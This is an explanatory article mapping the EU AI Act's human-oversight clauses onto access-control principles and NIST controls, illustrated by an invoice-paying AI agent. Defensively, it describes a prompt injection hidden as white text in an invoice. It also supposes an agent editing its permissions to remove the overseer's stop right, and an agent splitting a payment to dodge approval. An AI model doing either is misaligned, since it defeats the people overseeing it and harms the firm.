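# Human oversight requirements for AI systems and what access control can do to meet them

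## What human oversight asks for and what access control provides

Human oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means that people monitor the system while it is in use and have the knowledge and power to prevent or reduce harm from it. Laws, ethical guidelines and company policies call for such oversight. The best-known legal requirement is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk. An overseer is a person an organisation assigns to this work, and may also be the system's user.

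Access control is an older subject from computer security. It means deciding which person or program may perform which operation on which resource, and enforcing that decision. For example, a bank's software may let a cashier look up an account but not raise its overdraft limit. Access control is relevant to human oversight because much of what oversight requires looks like a matter of access rights. An overseer must be able to see what the system does, overrule it and switch it off.

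Human oversight and access control most often apply together to AI agents, in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools over several steps. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, describe a model that calls tools in a loop on a person's behalf. For example, a user might tell an agent to find recent emails about an event, summarise them and save the summary. The model turns this into a search, some retrievals and a write to disk. Each of these requests to a program or service is a tool call.

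Suppose a firm runs an agent that reads its suppliers' invoices and prepares the payments. A clerk files the invoices and starts the agent. A manager approves or rejects each payment, and the firm's payment program sends the money only after approval. An overseer watches the agent's work and can hold a suspicious payment or stop the agent.

### Monitoring, intervention and shutdown

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity whose goal is to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Because oversight is deliberate, the organisation has to name its overseers, train them and give them a place in its structure. The definition contains two tasks, monitoring and intervention. Monitoring means continually observing the system's behaviour and outputs and comparing them with a benchmark, such as a performance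 threshold or a legal standard. When monitoring reveals a risk, the overseer intervenes by correcting an output, halting a process, flagging a case, passing the decision to a superior or having the system retrained.

On this account, shutdown is one of several interventions, but it deserves separate treatment because it acts on the running program rather than on a single action. An overseer who holds a doubtful payment affects only that payment, and the invoice agent carries on with the next invoice. To stop the agent, she needs a right over the program itself, and the program must have no means of preventing her. A firm can easily provide the power to hold payments and forget the power to stop the agent.

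Researchers disagree about whether monitoring is part of oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines oversight as one or more people supervising a system, usually with the power to change how it runs or what results from it. It treats monitoring the system's performance as a separate duty that an overseer may also have. Kevin Baum and Markus Langer co-wrote both papers, so the disagreement is not between rival schools. It also seems to matter little in practice, because Sterz and colleagues require the overseer to know what state the system is in and which risks are near, and a person or tool has to monitor the system to provide that information.

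Oversight also happens on different timescales. In examples from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient, while a system designer notices a model drifting over many tasks and eventually retrains it. Access control acts when a request is made, so it is most useful to the radiologist and mainly provides the designer with records.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

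Appointing a human overseer does not by itself reduce risk. Sterz and colleagues take risk reduction as the main purpose of oversight and identify four conditions, all of which an overseer must meet to be effective.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much the overseer needs depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that assesses university applications, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the recommendation and report the problem to the provider. The condition fails when the stop button is broken or the organisation ignores the overseer's actions by default. Sterz and colleagues call these pseudo-options. An unattractive option still counts, such as a button that halts a whole production line. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control,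 in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

Epistemic access means that the overseer knows enough about the situation in which she has to decide. She must understand, though not perfectly, what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. A physician with little experience of a disease may lack epistemic access because she does not recognise a diagnostic system's wrong diagnosis, even though she is free to reject it. The overseer in the invoice firm lacks it if her screen shows the amount of each payment but not that the supplier's bank account differs from last month's.

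Self-control is the ability to decide on a course of action and follow through with it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, whose self-control is undermined because the job is so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. Severe lack of sleep also undermines self-control. People can still have self-control when they react quickly, and the paper counts a worker who hits the stop button milliseconds before a robot injures someone as being in control of himself.

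The last condition is that the overseer has fitting intentions, meaning that he wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees a university admissions system could deliberately overwrite the outputs that rank people of colour highly, and would do more harm the more power and knowledge he had. Conflicting duties do less damage. A personnel manager who must invite only the best candidates and also guard against unfair selection may find that the only way to correct unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable on paper. A manager in the invoice firm who earns a bonus for paying suppliers quickly would face a similar conflict.

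On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together amount to moral responsibility, and an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues add that effectiveness comes in degrees, but they leave open how much is enough in a given setting, so their account sets no threshold for a legal requirement of "effective" oversight.

Their paper lists sixteen factors that typically help or hinder an overseer, including training, exhaustion, time pressure and the design of the system. Five of them are technical, such as intervention options and the understandability of the system. According to the list, the technical factors improve causal power and epistemic access, but not self-control or intentions. The list is illustrative and not based on measurements, but it gives a reasonable first expectation for access control, which is itself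 a technical measure. Access control can give an overseer the right to stop the system and view the records, but it cannot prevent exhaustion, and its only protection against bad intentions is to limit what one person can do alone.

### Authentication, authorisation and the access matrix

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) explains protection using the analogy of a guard. The designer builds an impenetrable wall around each thing that needs separate protection, makes a door in the wall and posts a guard at the door. The guard has to establish who or what is making a request, for example with a password. This is authentication. The guard also has to decide whether that person or program may do what it requests, which is authorisation. Saltzer and Schroeder call whatever holds the rights a "principal", and they note that the principal is also the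 unit of accountability. If two clerks share one login, nobody can later tell from the records which of them acted.

Even in 1975, access control was partly meant to bring the right person into a decision. In one of the paper's examples, an airline lets its reservation agents make and cancel bookings but not print the passenger list, so that the correct level of management reviews any request for the list from a law enforcement agency. The paper's glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that people must follow before they get access and that makes room for human judgment about whether they need it. The term did not catch on, but it fits the manager's approval of a payment well.

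The standard way of writing down who may do what is the access matrix, which Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, set out for operating systems. Each row stands for a subject, meaning a person or program that makes requests. (Lampson's own word is "domain".) Each column stands for an object that needs protection. The cell where they cross lists the operations that the subject may perform on the object. For the invoice firm, a matrix with four subjects and four objects is enough:

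| Subject | Invoice file | Payment | Agent process | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | read | prepare | none | none |
| Clerk | read, add, correct | read | start | none |
| Manager | read | read, approve, reject | none | read |
| Overseer | read | read, hold | pause, stop | read |

When the agent makes a tool call to prepare a payment of €4,800 against an invoice, the payment program authenticates the caller, for instance by a secret key that only the agent's process holds. It then looks in the agent's row under "Payment", finds "prepare" and carries out the request. If the agent had tried to approve the same payment, the program would have found no "approve" entry and refused.

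The agent appears in the matrix twice, as a subject that makes requests and as an object that people act on. Lampson treated running programs as objects because of a problem he found in an idealised system where processes could only send each other messages. Nobody could control a runaway process in that system, because no one could force it to do anything or destroy it. Controlling a process from outside requires a right over it, such as the overseer's "pause, stop".

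The log column grants none of the four subjects the right to write. The payment program makes the entries itself as it handles requests, so the subjects can't alter the record of their own actions.

The protection an access matrix provides depends on who can change it. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of checking whether a user named O'Hara could get at file X. One must check whether O'Hara has access, whether he may change the list of those who have access, whether he may change who may change that list, and so on. If the invoice agent could edit the matrix, it could remove the overseer's right to stop it. Lampson discussed a closely related problem. For systems in which the owners of an object may remove each other's access, he proposed a "protected" mark that prevents the removal. He thought its most important use was to keep a program under test from removing the access of the debugger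 that examines it.

### The reference monitor

Written rules still have to be enforced. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a panel report that the United States Air Force received a year after Lampson's paper, dealt with computers that people with different security clearances would have to share. The older defence was to keep outsiders away from the machine, but the panel worried about a malicious user who already had legitimate access and could run his own programs. An AI agent working in a firm's systems is in much the same position, whether or not anyone thinks of it as malicious.

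The panel proposed the reference monitor, a component that checks every request a program makes to use another program, data or a device against a list of what is allowed. Anderson states three requirements for the mechanism that does this checking.

- It must be tamper-proof, since anyone who can alter the mechanism can make its answers worthless.
- The system must always invoke it. If some group of programs may skip the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same standards.
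- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

The report applied these requirements to GCOS III, an operating system of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory, but most of the operating system ran in a state that suspended this check, which violated the second requirement. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor would not have met the requirements either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to test completely. Several penetration exercises against GCOS III had succeeded.

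Anderson's sample matrix includes rights of one subject over another, among them "block" and "stop", so a monitor can guard a shutdown command just as it guards a file. According to the report, the concept depends on reliable authentication of all users at all times, physical security, protected communications and working hardware, which must be provided separately. In the invoice firm, a thief who has the manager's password can approve payments even when the monitor is working correctly.

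### Principles for designing the controls

Saltzer and Schroeder's paper is still the usual reference for the principles of secure design. It lists eight principles, plus two that it describes as a poorer fit for computers, and presents all ten more as warnings than as absolute rules. Six of the ten are directly relevant to oversight.

Least privilege means giving a person or program only the rights that its present task needs. The invoice agent may only prepare payments, so the worst it can do is draft a bad one, which the manager can still reject. Least privilege also makes misuse easier to trace, because fewer programs hold the right that was misused.

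Fail-safe defaults means that the system refuses a request unless a rule permits it. This makes mistakes easier to notice. If an administrator forgets to give the clerk a right that he needs, the clerk soon complains. If the system instead allows every request that no rule forbids, a forgotten prohibition lets requests through and may go unnoticed in normal use.

Complete mediation requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorized. Saltzer and Schroeder extend this requirement beyond normal operation to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. They are skeptical of programs that save time by reusing the results of earlier checks. If the firm withdraws the agent's right to prepare payments at ten o'clock, but the payment program still relies on a check from nine, the agent can still prepare payments.

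Separation of privilege requires two keys instead of one. If different people or programs hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open the lock. The paper's examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and the launch of nuclear weapons. Business practice has a related rule, separation of duty, which divides a sensitive operation so that no one person or program can complete it alone. In the invoice firm, the agent prepares and the manager approves. This comes closest to a technical answer to bad intentions, which fall under one of the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues. It doesn't change anyone's intentions, but it means that a person with bad ones needs a second person to complete the operation.

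The principle of psychological acceptability requires an interface easy enough that users routinely apply the protection correctly. An approval screen that makes the manager open four windows to compare an invoice with its payment violates this principle, and she will probably stop comparing them.

Compromise recording, one of the two additions, is the idea that a reliable record of a breach can sometimes replace more elaborate measures to prevent it. For example, a thief can easily break into a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock, but has to damage the cabinet to do so, and the next legitimate user will see the damage. Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that this works on computers, where a clever attacker can undo the damage and erase the record of it. An audit log, a protected record of who did what, when and under whose authority, is therefore only as reliable as its protection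 from those whose actions it records. Even a perfect log cannot stop a payment that has already left the bank.

### Instructions inside the invoice

These principles date from a time when programs did what their code specified. A language model also acts on what it reads, which makes possible prompt injection, where text an agent reads makes it follow someone else's instructions. A thief could send the firm an invoice with a notice, in white text on a white background, that the supplier has changed banks and payment must go to a new account. The manager would see an ordinary invoice, but the agent may treat the hidden notice as part of its task.

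Filtering out all instructions would not work, because agents need some of the instructions they find. Christodorescu and colleagues note that a tool's documentation is supposed to change an agent's behaviour, and that an agent summarising one item in a software project may rightly decide to include a second item on which the first depends. An invoice is an awkward case because it is itself a request to pay a certain sum into a certain account. They argue that harmful instructions differ from useful ones in where they came from and how far they change the task, and that current agents have poor ways of establishing the source.

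For the same reason, the model cannot serve as its own reference monitor. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a model that correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time and observe that attackers can exploit the remaining 1%. Nobody can prove that a language model will always apply a policy, and attackers can search systematically for harmless-looking inputs that get past it. A €10,000 payment limit in the agent's instructions is therefore a different kind of safeguard from the same limit in the payment program, which enforces it whatever the model has read.

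Such limits suit the invoice agent because its task is fixed and the firm can write the matrix in advance. A general assistant has no fixed task, so nobody knows the minimum rights it needs until the user makes a request. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user tells a browser agent to comment on item 745 in a project tracker and then to summarise the item. The first task requires the right to write in one comment box, and the second requires only the right to read. Complete mediation is also harder when an agent works by clicking and typing on web pages. A rule about mouse clicks does little to control payments, so a designer has to find a level at which requests identify the action, as the tool call "prepare payment" does.

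### A permitted payment can still be wrong

Whether access control can meet a given oversight requirement depends on a question with two halves. Can someone write the requirement as a rule about who may do what? And can something that the AI system is unable to alter check that rule at the moment of the request? (Which rules a monitor can enforce in principle is a subject with a formal theory of its own.)

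"No payment leaves without the manager's approval" meets both conditions. So does "the overseer can stop the agent", provided that the stop command acts on the process from outside. "The manager understands what she approves" fails the first condition because understanding is not an operation on an object. The firm can substitute a rule that the payment program can check, such as keeping the approval button locked until the manager has opened the invoice, but she can open it without reading it. "The agent prepares only payments that the firm owes" looks like a rule about who may do what, but it fails the second condition because the payment program has no access to the facts that determine whether the firm owes a payment.

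Suppose a thief forges an invoice for €4,800 of office paper, using a real supplier's letterhead and his own bank account. The clerk adds it to the file, the agent reads it and prepares the payment, and the manager approves. The matrix permits each of these steps, and the log is complete and accurate, but the firm has still lost the money. A misread decimal point could lead to an equally well-authorised mistake. The manager had the causal power she needed but lacked epistemic access.

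Business computing faced this problem long before AI. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, Clark and Wilson (1987) argued that the main security concern in commerce is the integrity of data, whereas most discussion of security had focused on secrecy. *Integrity*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides on the paper, gives the central requirement that no user, even an authorised one, may change data in a way that damages the firm's assets. A system therefore has to check more than authorisation. *The Clark-Wilson Model*, a University of Texas lecture, lists four concerns that the model combines: authentication, audit, separation of duty and "well-formed transactions". Well-formed transactions let users change data only in constrained ways that keep the records consistent. In a bank, for example, the day's opening funds plus deposits minus withdrawals must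 equal the funds on hand at the close.

Consistency rules of this kind would help the invoice firm a good deal. The payment program could refuse any payment whose amount differs from the invoice, or whose account is missing from a list of verified supplier accounts that the agent cannot edit. The second rule stops both the forged invoice and the hidden line of white text. However, these rules only compare records with each other. If a genuine supplier bills for paper that never arrived, all the records may match, so someone has to check whether the paper came.

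Some wrong payments can be detected only by looking at several requests together. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that existing policy software judges each request on its own, while the danger with agents often lies in a sequence of individually permitted actions whose combination nobody authorised. Tallam works at a company and is proposing a new architecture, so this criticism of existing products should be treated with some caution, but the invoice firm shows that the problem is real. Suppose the firm lets payments under €1,000 go out without the manager's approval. An agent could then split a €4,800 bill into five payments of €960 without breaking any rule in the matrix. A cumulative limit per supplier would catch the split if somebody had thought to set one beforehand and the payment program kept a running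 total.

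## Article 14 of the EU AI Act, requirement by requirement

The EU's AI Act divides the duties for a high-risk system between its provider, which develops the system and places it on the market, and its deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. A company that sells diagnostic software is a provider, and the hospital that buys it is a deployer. Article 14 sets out what people must be able to do while the system is in use. Article 14 does not bind the invoice firm, because the Act does not class paying suppliers as a high-risk use, but the firm can still illustrate some of the clauses.

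The duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education and migration, and 2 August 2028 for systems inside products that other EU laws regulate. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14; the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* is the same as the 2024 text.

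### The clauses beside a catalogue of security controls

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, usually called SP 800-53, a large catalogue of safeguards from which organisations choose. Each control's code begins with two letters for its family, such as AC for access control or AU for audit. A number in brackets marks an enhancement, so AC-3(2) is the second enhancement of the third control in the access control family. The catalogue also covers training, incident reporting and power switches, so comparing Article 14 with all of it overstates what access control in the narrow sense can do.

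In the table, "met" means that an organisation applying the controls properly would do what the clause requires. "Partly met" means that an important part of the requirement would remain unmet. These are technical comparisons, not legal findings of conformity.

| Clause | Requirement | Closest controls in SP 800-53 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | People can oversee the system effectively while it is in use | System monitoring (SI-4) | Partly met |
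| 14(3) | Oversight matches the risk; the provider builds it in or specifies it for the deployer | Risk assessment (RA-3), system documentation (SA-5) | Partly met |
| 14(4)(a) | Overseers understand the system's capacities and limitations | None | Without a counterpart |
| 14(4)(a) | Overseers monitor its operation and detect anomalies | System monitoring (SI-4), audit record review (AU-6) | Partly met |
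| 14(4)(b) | Overseers remain aware of automation bias | None | Without a counterpart |
| 14(4)(c) | Overseers interpret the output correctly | None | Without a counterpart |
| 14(4)(d) | Overseers can decline to use the system, or disregard or override its output | Access enforcement (AC-3) | Met |
| 14(4)(d) | Overseers can reverse its output | Transaction recovery (CP-10(2)) | Partly met |
| 14(4)(e) | Overseers can intervene or stop the system | Access enforcement (AC-3), emergency shutoff (PE-10) | Met |
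| 14(4)(e) | The system halts in a safe state | Fail in known state (SC-24) | Partly met |
| 14(5) | Two people separately verify a biometric identification | Dual authorization (AC-3(2)), separation of duties (AC-5) | Partly met |
| Recital 73 | The system cannot override its built-in constraints | Least privilege (AC-6), reference monitor (AC-25) | Met |
| 12 | The system records events automatically | Audit record generation (AU-12), protection of audit information (AU-9) | Met |
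| 15(5) | The system resists third parties who try to alter its use, outputs or performance | Access enforcement (AC-3), access restrictions for change (CM-5) | Partly met |
| 26(2) | The deployer chooses overseers with competence, training, authority and support | Account management (AC-2), role-based training (AT-3) | Partly met |
| 26(5) | The deployer monitors the system, reports risks and suspends use | Incident reporting (IR-6) | Partly met |
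| 26(6) | The deployer keeps the logs for at least six months | Audit record retention (AU-11) | Met |

### What the provider builds and what the deployer does

Article 14(1) requires the provider to design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively during use. SI-4 gives an organisation tools for monitoring a system and detecting attacks or unauthorised use. A security control provides only the tools, but effective oversight also depends on the people using them.

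Article 14(2) has no row because it states an aim. Oversight must prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights during intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The clause emphasises risks that remain after the provider has applied the Act's other requirements, so a provider cannot substitute human oversight for accuracy or security.

Article 14(3) ties the amount of oversight to the system's risk, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The Spanish AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), explains the article in a non-binding guideline that grew out of Spain's pilot of the Act with companies. The guideline's main examples are imaginary systems. In one of them, a system proposes insulin doses from a patient's blood values, and a doctor validates or adjusts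 each dose. The provider can build the screen the doctor uses, but the hospital has to make sure that a doctor is there.

RA-3 and SA-5 help with this division of labour. RA-3 requires an organisation to assess what could go wrong, and SA-5 requires it to obtain documentation from the developer on how to run the system securely. Neither control specifies how much supervision a given level of autonomy needs, so the verdict is only "partly met".

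Recital 73 is closer to computer security than anything in Article 14. A recital explains a law and guides its interpretation but creates no duty of its own. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, a law firm's online copy of the text, says that oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee that the system has operational constraints "that cannot be overridden by the system itself" and that it responds to the human operator. A reference monitor does this for any constraint that can be stated as a rule about operations. AC-25 repeats Anderson's three requirements for such a monitor, and AC-6 limits the system's own rights. For example, a maximum insulin dose would satisfy the recital if the pump's controller enforced it.

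### The five abilities in Article 14(4)

The provider must supply the system so that overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do five things. Under this wording, the provider must make it possible for overseers to understand the system, for example, but does not have to guarantee that a particular overseer understands it.

The first ability, in point (a), combines understanding and monitoring. AT-3, the SP 800-53 control for role-based training, is arguably a counterpart to understanding. A hospital could connect it to access control by locking doctors out of the dosing system if they don't have a current training certificate. But the lock checks only the certificate, and a doctor who passed the course in March may have forgotten by September that the system performs badly for children.

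Access control helps more with monitoring, because it can give the overseer the necessary data and stop others from hiding it. However, SI-4 and AU-6 were written for security events, and an AI system can go wrong without producing one. AESIA's second imaginary case is a system that proposes how much public aid a family should receive. If it proposes less for one family than for similar families, every log entry may look normal. The guideline therefore calls for information on how consistent the predictions are across similar families and how accurate they turned out to be.

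Point (b) concerns automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. The provider must enable overseers to remain aware of this tendency, which requires less than enabling them to resist it. Whether awareness helps people catch more errors has to be tested by experiment. No security control provides either awareness or resistance, and a log can offer at most hints of over-reliance. If a log shows that the manager in the invoice firm approved 500 payments last month, took about four seconds over each and rejected none, she may have stopped checking them, or the agent may have prepared all 500 correctly.

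The ability to interpret the output, in point (c), also has no counterpart in access control. A recruiter who sees that an applicant scored 80 might take this for an 80% chance of success when it means that the applicant ranked above 80% of the others. Permission to read the score doesn't prevent this mistake. AESIA's advice on transparency is that the system should present the general picture before the details, use language that suits the reader and show what would have to change for the result to be different. For example, a family whose application for aid failed could learn what would have made it succeed.

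Point (d) is much easier for access control. Overseers must be able, in any particular situation, to choose not to use the system or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The first three are rights that fit in an access matrix, and AC-3 requires the software to enforce them. Any program that acts on the output must also follow the overseer's decision, or these rights are of little use.

AESIA distinguishes a "human in the loop", who validates each action before it happens, from a "human on the loop", who can reverse an action afterwards. For high-risk systems it usually recommends a human in the loop, because some effects on people's rights are hard to undo. CP-10(2) covers transaction recovery, which can return a database to its earlier state but cannot undo an injection given to a patient. AESIA also asks that the system record both the action it proposed or carried out and the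 action the responsible person finally took. This record shows how often and in which cases people disagreed with the system.

Finally, under point (e), overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it through a stop button or similar procedure. The rights to intervene and to interrupt are both ordinary access rights over a running process, and PE-10 provides for physical power shutoff switches that unauthorised people cannot operate. The verdict for the right to stop is therefore "met", but engineering a stop function that an AI agent cannot obstruct is a separate problem.

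The clause also requires the halt to end in a safe state, which the catalogue only partly covers. Under SC-24, an organisation chooses in advance the state into which a system should fail, but which state is safe depends on the use. A payment agent can stop, whereas an insulin pump that stops may leave a patient without insulin. AESIA's guideline therefore combines a mechanism for immediate deactivation with a continuity plan, so that the process the system supported can continue without it.

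### Logs, attackers and the deployer's duties

Overseers learn about a system largely from its records. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, follow the system after it has gone on the market, and monitor its operation. AU-12 covers event recording, which is an old task in computer security.

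AU-9 requires the records to be protected from alteration, which Article 12 does not mention. The enhancement in Tenable's *Dual Authorization* also requires two authorised people to approve moving or deleting audit information that the organisation has selected. A deployer that followed the catalogue would therefore have more trustworthy logs than the wording of Article 12 requires.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that, after the Omnibus, the clause requires systems to be resilient when unauthorised third parties try to alter their use, outputs or performance. The article lists AI-specific attacks, such as manipulating the training data or designing inputs that cause the model to make mistakes. Oversight depends on cybersecurity because an attacker who controls the outputs also controls what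 the overseer sees.

Access control can restrict who changes the training data or the model. An enhancement in *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change* requires two qualified individuals for changes to chosen components, both able to judge whether a change is correct. Access control does little against an input designed to cause a mistake, because the attacker may send it through a channel that is open to everyone. For example, a job applicant can hide text for the model in a CV that they are allowed to submit. Article 15's wording concerns third parties, so interference by the AI system itself falls under recital 73 rather than this clause.

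The European Commission's *Article 26*, which sets out the deployer's duties, requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Access control can provide part of the authority by giving the overseer the right to stop the system. The rest depends on management. An overseer has little real authority if her boss restarts the system each time she stops it, and access control cannot give her enough colleagues or time.

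Deployers must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk as the Act defines it, they must inform the provider or distributor and the supervisory authority without undue delay and suspend use. After a serious incident, they must inform the provider immediately. IR-6 covers the reporting, and rights over the running program cover the suspension, but someone has to recognise the risk first. Deployers must also keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. AU-11 easily covers retention, although six months may be too short to notice a slow drift in, for example, who receives aid.

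### Two people for one biometric match

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a station camera with a database. The deployer may not act or make a decision based on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Recital 73 allows the two people to come from the same organisation or different ones, and one may be the person who operates the system. To limit the burden, the recital also suggests that recording the two verifications automatically in the system's logs could be enough. Article 12 requires those logs to identify the people involved, which a shared login would prevent.

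The idea has a long history in business, where separation of duty protects against fraud. In Clark and Wilson's example of a purchase, different people authorise the order, record the arrival of the goods, record the invoice and authorise the payment. The records then match what happened unless some of these people conspire. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* also aims to reduce the abuse of authorised privileges by anyone acting without collusion.

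Article 14(5) also relies on more than one person, but for a somewhat different purpose. Its two reviewers do the same job, whereas Clark and Wilson's employees each do a different one. The recital justifies the rule by the significant consequences of an incorrect match. Both reviewers can approve an incorrect match without colluding, because two honest people can misread the same blurred photograph.

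Suppose a system produces 1,000 wrong matches and two reviewers each mistakenly confirm 20% of them. If their mistakes are independent, the second reviewer confirms 20% of the 200 that the first confirmed, so both confirm 40 wrong matches, or 4% of the total.

Now suppose that half of each reviewer's misses have a cause that fools both, such as a close resemblance between two people. Both reviewers then confirm the same 100 wrong matches. Each also misses 100 of the remaining 900, or one in nine, independently of the other. The second reviewer therefore misses about one in nine of the 100 that the first missed, which is about 11. In total, both confirm about 111 of the 1,000 wrong matches, or 11%, almost three times as many as in the independent case.

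In general, if each reviewer misses a proportion p, and a shared cause makes both miss a proportion c, the proportion that both miss is c + (p − c)² / (1 − c). When shared causes are common, the first term makes up most of the total. A third reviewer with the same weakness would reduce the 111 only to about 101. If the second reviewer always follows the first one's decision, the two together miss 20%, the same as one reviewer alone.

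The second check also means losing more correct matches. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of them and both must confirm, the deployer loses nearly 10%. That loss may well be acceptable for a decision that could lead to an arrest.

Dual authorization can enforce much of this. The software can withhold the identification from everyone who might act on it until it has two confirmations, refuse a second confirmation from the same account, and hide the first reviewer's decision until the second has entered hers. It cannot sharpen a blurred image or detect whether either reviewer looked at it, so it only partly meets the clause. An administrator who can create accounts could also invent the second reviewer. AC-5 offers some protection by separating the people who administer access control from those who administer the audit functions, so the administrator could not remove the trace the false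 account would leave.

Requiring two people to approve use of the stop button is a poor idea, because an overseer who has to find a colleague before stopping a dangerous system may be too late. myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization* advises organisations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when public safety calls for an immediate response.

The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. Under Article 26, police still need authorisation to use identification on earlier recordings in a targeted search for a suspect or a convicted person. They must get it in advance or within 48 hours, from a judicial authority or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to judicial review. They do not need it for the first identification of a potential suspect on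 the basis of objective and verifiable facts. If the authority refuses, the police must stop at once and delete the personal data linked to that use. Police also may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the system's output. The authorisation resembles Clark and Wilson's version of separation of duty, because one body seeks to use the system and another permits it.

### Whether an AI reviewer can be the second person

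Article 14 requires both reviewers of a remote biometric identification to be natural persons, so a second AI system cannot replace either of them, and the original system's match does not count as a confirmation. NIST's dual authorization likewise requires two individuals, and the guidance for CM-5 makes them accountable for the change they approve, which a program cannot be in the same sense.

Elsewhere the choice is open, so the invoice firm could replace the manager with a second model, which would not get tired, to review each payment. Whether this provides separation of duty depends partly on whether both models can fail from a shared cause, as in the calculation. If both read the same invoice, the same hidden instruction may mislead both, most likely if they are copies of one model. A reviewer that works only from the verified list of supplier accounts has a better chance of catching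 the error.

It also matters who controls the reviewer. An employee who can change the instructions of both the agent and its reviewer can complete a fraudulent payment alone, even though the log records that one program prepared the payment and another approved it. Under Clark and Wilson's principle, the firm would have to count the people who control the programs.

An AI reviewer makes more sense as an additional check. If it caught half of the 111 wrong matches that two people had confirmed, about 56 would remain. That assumes the two people check as carefully as before, and they may not if they know software will check the match after them.

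### Checklists and tests

Three rows in the table have no counterpart in the catalogue, and the controls in several others don't cover human judgment, so an auditor needs other evidence that oversight works. Gaube and colleagues, who wrote their framework partly in response to Article 14, observe that calls for human oversight typically don't specify what it should involve. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to test oversight. It is a position paper without experiments of its own, but it has some practical weight because Lazar works at Germany's federal office for information security.

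A checklist turns the clauses into items that an auditor can tick. The paper's examples include whether the overseer has been made aware of the tendency to trust AI outputs too much, whether she has received adequate training and whether there is a stop button. Checklists are cheap and resemble existing audits, but an organisation may pass without its overseers preventing any harm. A longer list doesn't solve this, because one could always add another requirement on the overseer's skills or the maximum length of her shift.

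In an empirical test, overseers monitor the system for a set period, and researchers measure whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override the decisions that need overriding. Researchers could also compare several designs, such as different ways of explaining the output. Langer and colleagues consider such tests better evidence of effectiveness but warn that they require people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, that the results may not carry over from a hospital to a bank, and that nobody has established how often to repeat them after a software update or a change of staff. Some requirements also lack a correct answer to test against. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once.

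They suggest combining the checklist with an empirical test, for example by running the test when the checklist gives no clear result. This seems sensible for the stop button, where a checklist and a brief trial may be enough. It seems less suitable for automation bias, where the checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. Langer and colleagues make the related point that, without concrete standards, an organisation facing an audit after the fact can defend almost any arrangement as the best possible one.

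AESIA's guideline includes a modest empirical test of human oversight. The provider builds in a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer analyses how the future overseers respond. In the insulin example, the system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to mark it as wrong and enter the correct one. The mode may run only in test environments, since in real use it could cause the harm that oversight is supposed to prevent. This restriction also limits what the test can show, because a doctor who expects planted errors is probably more alert than she would be in routine work.

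The test also needs enough planted errors to estimate a reviewer's success rate precisely. A doctor who catches 18 out of 20 scores 90%, but with so few trials, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. For a pair of biometric reviewers, the deployer should give both the same planted errors and count how many both miss, because individual scores don't show whether the reviewers miss the same ones. If each misses 20 out of 100 and their errors are independent, they should share about four misses. A result near eleven would suggest a common cause.

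The guideline also recommends training that ends with an assessment, but the documents it lists mostly reflect a checklist approach. The first 24 of the 32 items cover how the system supports the Act's other requirements, from risk management to cybersecurity, and how the interface lets the deployer monitor them. One item concerns automation bias. It covers manuals that describe the forced-error function, but no item covers the results of using that function.

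### The draft standard on human oversight

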